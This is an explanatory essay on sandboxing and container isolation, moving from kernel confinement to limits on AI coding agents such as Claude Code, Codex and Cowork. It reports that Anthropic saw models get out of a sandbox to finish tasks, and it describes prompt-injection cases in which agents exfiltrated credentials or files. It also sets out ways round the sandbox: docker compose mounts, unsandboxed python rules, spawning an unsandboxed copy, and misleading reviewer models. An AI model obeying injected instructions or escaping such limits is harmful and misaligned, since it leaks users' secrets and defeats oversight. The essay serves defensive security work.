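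Depthfirst, a company that sells AI security tools, gives a much larger number for Linux, 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published so far in 2026, and Cybernews repeats it. This count is a poor measure of the risk of escape, because Linux developers assign a vulnerability number to almost any fix that might affect security, including many for bugs that an attacker in a container could never use. Depthfirst also complains that Linux distributions are slow to pass fixes on to users, which matters more than the count to someone who runs containers.

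### Reaching less of the host's kernel

Administrators can respond by reducing the kernel code that a confined program can call. A seccomp filter like Docker's does this with little overhead. It also protects against undiscovered flaws that can be reached only through blocked calls. But a filter has to allow the calls a program needs, and many programs need Unix sockets and thread locks, where two of the flaws described above were found.

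Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host. Its main part, the Sentry, is an ordinary process that carries out most Linux system calls itself. For example, if a confined program opens a network connection, the Sentry's network code normally handles it. Google wrote the Sentry in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors.

The Sentry still relies on the host's kernel for memory and processor time, but a seccomp filter limits it to a small set of system calls. An attacker would usually have to take over the Sentry, then find a flaw in the part of the host's kernel that the Sentry can reach. A user of gVisor therefore still has to trust that part of the kernel, as well as the Sentry and the processor. Some programs fail under gVisor because the Sentry does not support every Linux feature.

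### A separate kernel in a virtual machine

A virtual machine gives each workload its own kernel, as Oracle's kernel zones do. The processor's virtualization features confine this guest system to its own memory. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, imitates devices such as disks and network cards. An attacker who exploits the Unix socket flaw inside a virtual machine would control only the guest's kernel.

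Amazon wrote Firecracker, a small virtual machine monitor, for services that run many customers' short programs on the same machines. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) measured its overhead in *Firecracker*. Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured gVisor against ordinary containers in *The True Cost of Containing*.

| System | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Simple system calls | At least 2.2 times slower |
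| gVisor | Memory allocation | 2.5 times slower |
| gVisor | Large downloads | 2.8 times slower |
| gVisor | Opening files stored outside the Sentry | 216 times slower |
| Firecracker | Time until the customer's program starts | Less than 125 milliseconds |
| Firecracker | Extra memory for each virtual machine | About 3 megabytes, against 131 for QEMU, a general-purpose monitor |
| Firecracker | Small disk reads per second | About 13,000, where the hardware could do 340,000 |

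gVisor would barely slow a program that mostly computes, but it could badly slow one that opens thousands of small files. Google has since changed how gVisor intercepts system calls and opens files, so the 2019 figures probably overstate its current overhead. Firecracker's figures come from Amazon's own engineers, and the 3 megabytes exclude the memory the guest's kernel uses.

Virtual machines also depend on code that can have bugs. In 2024, Synacktiv audited bhyve, FreeBSD's virtual machine system, for 20 person-days and found 22 issues. Four of them, in the code for an emulated security chip, a USB controller and a disk interface, could let an attacker in a guest run code on the host. The disk interface passed the guest's commands directly to the host's kernel. FreeBSD fixed all four in September 2024, but the escape that Calif reported in 2026 shows that flaws of this kind remained.

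Firecracker reduces this risk by offering only a few simple devices and no USB. Its users still trust those devices, the part of the host's Linux kernel that runs virtual machines, and the processor, which must not leak data between guests.

Both systems also confine the monitor itself. bhyve runs in Capsicum's capability mode, and Amazon starts Firecracker in a `chroot` directory with its own namespaces and a seccomp filter. An attacker who takes over the monitor still needs a second flaw, perhaps one like the Capsicum flaw that Synacktiv found in the same audit.

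## Confining software that an AI agent runs

None of the five mechanisms protected the shop's customer orders, because the web server had to read them and also use the network. An AI agent, a language model that acts through tools such as shell commands, creates the same problem on a developer's own computer. A coding agent usually runs commands under her account, which already owns the files that hold her source code, private keys and passwords for other services, so it can do serious damage without root. Splitting root's power therefore helps little, and the sandbox has to withhold some of an ordinary user's rights.

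### Commands that nobody chose in advance

A web server does much the same work every day, so an administrator can watch it and list what it needs. An agent may run a compiler, then a database client, then a script it wrote a minute earlier. Nobody can list the necessary files and system calls beforehand, so the sandbox has to allow whatever development tools commonly use.

The agent also reads text written by strangers and may follow instructions in it, a problem known as prompt injection. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example in which a developer asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix a bug described on a public website. The description includes a command that sends the project's latest change to an outside server, and Codex runs it. The early Unix `mail` program similarly let an outsider decide how it used power it legitimately held, because it wrote as root to a file the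 sender chose.

Training makes models harder to mislead, but they can still be misled. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. Anthropic has also seen its models get out of a sandbox to finish a task, with no attacker involved.

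Sometimes the harmful instruction comes from the user. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt from an email into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told Claude to send the colleague's Amazon cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 trials. Because the request came from the user, there was little basis for the model or a filter monitoring it to reject it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections would have prevented the theft.

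### Claude Code on a developer's computer

Claude Code at first asked for approval before every write, shell command or network connection. Anthropic later added a sandbox for shell commands, which uses bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. The sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic's documentation. Once a user turns it on, it applies to each command and every program the command starts.

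On Linux, the command runs in a network namespace with no direct connection to the outside. Its traffic can leave only through a proxy, a program that runs outside the sandbox and forwards network traffic. The proxy checks the name of the requested host against a list of allowed hosts, which starts empty. Most tools for downloading software can use the proxy. Plain `ssh` and most database clients do not use it, so they cannot connect even to a host on the list.

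A sandboxed command can write to the project's directory, a temporary directory and any others that the user has added. It can read almost any file on the computer, including files that hold credentials. The sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so the user must list them.

When a command first needs to connect to a new host, the user can approve that host for the session or permanently. The user can also exempt chosen commands from the sandbox. If a command fails, the model can request to rerun it outside the sandbox. Depending on the mode, the rerun requires approval from the user, requires approval from a second model, or proceeds without any check. An administrator can turn off these reruns and lock many other settings.

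Much of the agent runs outside the boundary. Claude's own tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and add-on programs called MCP servers run with the user's full access. To put everything behind one boundary, Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code in a container or in Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime.

### Codex on a developer's computer

Codex runs commands in a sandbox by default. The sandbox uses bubblewrap and a seccomp filter on Linux, with Landlock available as a fallback, and Seatbelt on macOS. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands can write to the project and to temporary directories but have no network access.

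OpenAI's default read access seems to be as broad as Claude Code's. OpenAI's *Permissions* gives an extra rule for making the rest of the disk unreadable, which would be unnecessary if the standard project profile already blocked those reads.

Codex keeps `.git`, the directory that holds a project's saved history, read-only, so a command that records a change there should need approval. Claude Code's sandbox allows such commands but protects the parts of `.git` that could make other programs run.

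A Codex user can approve individual actions, turn on network access or turn off the sandbox completely. According to OpenAI's account of its internal practice (OpenAI, 2026), its administrators allow only the read-only and project-writing modes, and employees cannot override this. The company's network policy allows some expected hosts, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

### Agents in containers and virtual machines

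Agents that run on a company's servers can have a stronger boundary, because they need no direct access to the user's computer. The claude.ai website runs Claude's code in gVisor, and each session has its own temporary files. This puts little of the user's property at risk, but the agent cannot work on files that remain on her computer.

Codex cloud runs in containers managed by OpenAI. It first runs a setup script to download software, giving the script full internet access and any credentials the user has configured. It then removes those credentials and starts the agent, which works offline unless the user has enabled internet access. GitHub's hosted Copilot agent instead runs behind a firewall that is on by default but allows software downloads from a recommended list of hosts. GitHub reports blocked requests in the agent's proposed code change.

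Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's own computer. Anthropic chose this design because office workers often cannot judge whether a shell command is safe. The virtual machine has its own Linux kernel and can access only the folder that the user selects and a folder of Claude's settings. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, which receives a limited token that Anthropic can revoke separately.

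| System | Can read by default | Can write by default | Can connect to by default | Who may widen access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with its sandbox on | Almost the whole computer | Project and temporary directories, except protected files | No host until someone approves it | The user, within any administrator's locks |
| Codex on the user's computer | Apparently most of the disk | Project and temporary directories, except protected files | Nothing | The user, within the administrator's requirements |
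| Codex cloud | The container's files | The container's files | Any host during setup, then none | Whoever configures the environment |
| Claude Cowork | The virtual machine and shared folders | The virtual machine and shared folders, unless mounted read-only | Hosts on a list | The user and the administrator |

### Fewer requests for approval

Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to them as the number grew. Adding the sandbox reduced these requests by 84%, because commands inside it no longer needed individual approval.

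OpenAI reports a larger reduction in stops for human approval from Auto-review, a feature that adds a second model at the sandbox boundary. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate its use inside the company with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, which left three interruptions for the user. Overall, sessions stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than under manual approval.

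Both companies measured their own products, and they measured interruptions rather than harm prevented. Users who approved 93% of requests were not necessarily careless, since most requests were probably harmless and auto-review approves an even higher share. Still, a person who sees three requests can examine each far more carefully than a person who sees 720.

### Installing dependencies and running the tests

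Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to install a JavaScript project's dependencies (packages of other people's code that the project uses) and run its tests. The agent runs `npm install`, which downloads the packages from an online registry, and then `npm test`. Some of the packages are private, so the developer keeps an access token for the registry in an environment variable, a setting that programs inherit. She is using Linux with the sandbox on and its other settings at their defaults.

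| Step | Permission needed | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Read the list of packages | Read the project | Allowed |
| Contact the registry | Connect to one host | Waits for her approval |
| Download private packages | Use the token | Allowed, because programs inherit it |
| Save the packages in the project | Write to the project | Allowed |
| Save copies in her home directory | Write outside the project | Refused until she adds that directory |
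| Run the packages' own installation scripts | Start programs | Allowed, under the same limits |
| Run the tests | Read the project and write temporary files | Allowed |
| Connect the tests to a database outside the sandbox | Reach the host's local network | Refused |

If one package is malicious and `npm` runs its installation script, the script can read the token from its environment and private keys from the home directory. It has no direct route to the attacker's server. A request through the proxy would show the developer a prompt with an unfamiliar host name, and refusing it would block that route too.

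However, the registry is already on the approved list, and the proxy does not check what a program does there. The script could try to upload the stolen token to the attacker's registry account. The proxy would allow this connection because it has the same destination as the legitimate download.

An outside researcher reported an attack of this kind on Claude Cowork. A malicious file in the shared folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's key for Anthropic's online service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account. The virtual machine worked as designed, but the proxy let the connection through because Cowork had to be able to contact Anthropic. Anthropic fixed the problem by adding another proxy inside the machine that accepts only requests carrying the machine's own session token.

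The developer can also hide the registry token from the script, which Anthropic calls masking. The sandboxed programs receive a meaningless placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real token in requests to hosts she names. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to make this replacement, and it does not decrypt traffic by default. If she masks the token without naming hosts, the proxy inserts the real token in requests to every approved host.

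Masking prevents the script from copying the token, but not from using it. If the token also permits publishing, the script could send the registry a request containing the placeholder, and the proxy would supply the real token. The attacker could then publish altered packages in the developer's name without seeing the token. A token that only permits downloads would prevent this, so the developer needs to limit what the token permits as well as where the proxy will send it.

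Codex running locally has no network access by default, so `npm install` needs approval. If the developer lets the whole command run outside the sandbox, a malicious install script in a package also runs outside it and can contact any server. It is safer to allow network access only to the package registry, which keeps the sandbox's other limits on the script in place.

In Codex cloud, the setup script can install the packages before the agent starts. Instructions hidden in a bug report then cannot make the agent reveal the registry token, because the token has been removed and the agent is offline. This separation does not protect against a malicious installation script in a package, which runs during setup with access to both the token and the whole internet. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, users of the same environment in business accounts also share its saved state, so harmful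 files left during setup might reach a colleague's task.

If the tests need a database, they can start one inside the sandbox, but they cannot use one already running in a Docker container on the same computer. The developer may therefore exempt `docker compose`, which starts containers from a description in the project, from the sandbox. The agent can then get around all the sandbox's file restrictions by editing that description so that Docker mounts the developer's home directory, or the entire disk, in a container.

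Even if nothing leaks during the task, the packages remain in the project directory. When the developer later runs the tests from her own terminal, the malicious code runs with all her rights and an open network connection, so it can read the token again and send it anywhere. OpenAI's documentation warns about scripts, build steps and package hooks that an agent writes inside the sandbox and someone later runs outside it. To avoid this, she has to run the finished project in a container or virtual machine too, at least until she trusts its packages.

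### Refusing by default

Agent sandboxes apply this lesson from FreeBSD jails more fully to network connections than to files. Claude Code approves no hosts at first, and Codex gives commands no network access. Both sandboxes let commands read most files on the computer, so a credentials file is exposed unless its owner remembers to protect it.

Broad reading is convenient because compilers and other tools keep files in many places, but the network restrictions then have to stop every theft. The attack on Cowork shows how one approved host can defeat them. Denying unnecessary reads as well would protect most of the developer's secrets even if the network restrictions failed. This Codex profile does both:

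```
default_permissions = "tests"

[permissions.tests]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.tests.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"

[permissions.tests.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.tests.network.domains]
"registry.npmjs.org" = "allow"
```

The sandbox keeps the project and temporary directories writable, denies access to the rest of the disk except files common tools need, and allows connections only to the registry. Claude Code has a setting that similarly blocks reading from the home directory and other places where users keep files.

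A sandbox also needs a safe default for when it cannot start. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, the restriction on user namespaces blocks bubblewrap unless an administrator adds a profile for it. If a package the sandbox requires is missing or the platform is unsupported, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox by default, though an administrator can make it exit instead. With its newer permission profiles, Codex refuses to run a command if the system cannot enforce the chosen policy. Refusing is safer because a user who has turned on a sandbox may not realize that commands are running without it.

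### Limiting scope and operations together

A list of approved hosts controls where a program may connect but not what it may do there, such as uploading files or publishing packages. Anthropic now thinks of each approved host as a "capability grant" covering every function the host offers.

Long lists of allowed domains are risky. For Codex cloud, OpenAI offers a list of about 70 domains that developers commonly need, including github.com, where anyone can open an account and store files. Users can also restrict the agent to web requests meant for reading. This blocks ordinary uploads, but a read request can still carry a little stolen data in its address.

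Some Codex rules have the opposite weakness of allowing an operation without limiting its scope. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users let any command beginning with `python` run outside the sandbox. Python can run any program the agent writes, so this rule allows almost everything. OpenAI's recommended rules are much narrower. One lets the `gh` tool view or list proposed code changes but not alter them.

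In Claude Cowork, the user or administrator chooses which folder to share and whether the agent may only read it, read and write, or read and write but not delete. Anthropic warns that the software must resolve symbolic links, which are files that point to other paths, before it checks whether a path is inside the shared folder. Otherwise a link in the folder can lead outside it, which is a modern version of the `chroot` problem.

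### Grants that amount to full control

CAP_SYS_ADMIN was dangerous because one permission led to many others. Several agent settings work the same way even though their names suggest something modest.

| Grant | How it can lead to much wider access |
|---|---|
| Docker's control socket | A container can mount the host's files |
| Unsandboxed `python` commands | The agent can write any program and run it |
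| Writing to shell startup files | The user's next terminal runs the agent's code |
| Apple Events on macOS | A command can ask other applications to act outside the sandbox |
| Turning off only the file restrictions | A command can edit the agent's own settings |

Trębacz and colleagues found that one user's Codex configuration always allowed the agent to start a second copy of Codex without a sandbox or approvals. The first agent could use the second to run any command it could not run directly.

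An administrator can apply Spengler's test for capabilities by asking whether an attacker who fully controlled the agent could use a grant to obtain everything else. If so, she should treat that grant as permission to run without a sandbox. That may be acceptable for some tasks, provided the agent runs in a virtual machine that contains nothing valuable.

### Settings and logs outside the sandbox

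If an agent can edit its own settings, it can remove its restrictions the next time it starts. Claude Code and Codex therefore prevent sandboxed commands from changing the main settings files, even though some of these are in the project directory. Claude Code also protects shell startup files in the project's top directory and the scripts that `git` runs automatically. Users cannot exempt individual files, but turning off file isolation removes the protection from all of them.

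Protecting existing settings is not enough if a stranger's project arrives with malicious ones. Claude Code used to load a project's settings before asking the user whether she trusted the folder, so a command that an attacker had put in those settings ran as soon as a developer opened the project. Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities of this general kind between mid-2025 and January 2026. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before loading such files.

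A project's settings can loosen some parts of Claude Code's sandbox after the user accepts the folder, unless an administrator has required the sandbox. They can never disable file isolation. This distinction is sensible, but it leaves individual developers responsible for reading settings that many will not know exist.

Logs need similar protection, because an agent that controls them can hide what it did. Codex can send records of commands, approvals and blocked connections to a separate collector, but this is off by default. OpenAI says that internally it combines these records with ordinary security alerts. The alerts show that a program did something unusual, and the agent's records help explain what the user asked for and why the program ran.

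A stronger boundary can make an agent harder to monitor. A Solaris administrator could see every process in every zone, but security software on a computer running Claude Cowork can detect only one virtual machine. Companies complained about this to Anthropic, and the current remedy lets their administrators retrieve event logs afterwards. The logs help with investigations but don't provide live monitoring.

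Even good logs cannot always show when an agent misuses legitimate authority. If malicious instructions in a document lead an agent to upload a file to an approved service, the log may show only a successful request that the agent had permission to make. Anthropic therefore tries to inspect tool results before the model reads them, although it admits that this inspection is imperfect and adds delay.

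### Restrictions that people switch off

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. The tools that fail in Claude Code's sandbox support this. Docker does not work inside it, and the JavaScript test runner `jest` can hang unless the user disables a helper program. On macOS, tools for GitHub and Google's cloud may fail when they check a server's identity. A `git` command can also fail when it needs to replace a protected file.

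A developer facing a deadline may exempt the tool and forget about the exemption, turn off the sandbox, write a rule as broad as the one for `python`, or approve requests without understanding them. Trębacz and colleagues report all of these problems among Codex users and argue that too many interruptions make an agent less safe.

The objection is strong, but a better default could avoid much of the problem. Instead of approving every connection to a registry that her project uses daily, a developer could approve the registry once, give the agent a download-only token, and save her attention for requests to reach her home directory or a new host. Temporary containers also help, since the agent can install and break things freely if the container holds only one project and no lasting credentials.

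Auto-review handles more of these decisions without asking anyone. In OpenAI's tests, it refused 90.3% of overreaching actions, such as unintended data transfers, and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. It refused 90.2% of a wider set of injected instructions, although the researchers considered many of the missed cases less serious. Anthropic's similar feature misses about 17% of overreaching actions, but the companies used different tests, so their figures are not directly comparable.

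A reviewing model can take over many hurried human decisions, but the sandbox is still necessary. OpenAI's testers misled Auto-review into approving commands. Auto-review also examines only requests to leave the sandbox, so it would not check the malicious package's upload of a stolen token to a registry that the developer had already approved.
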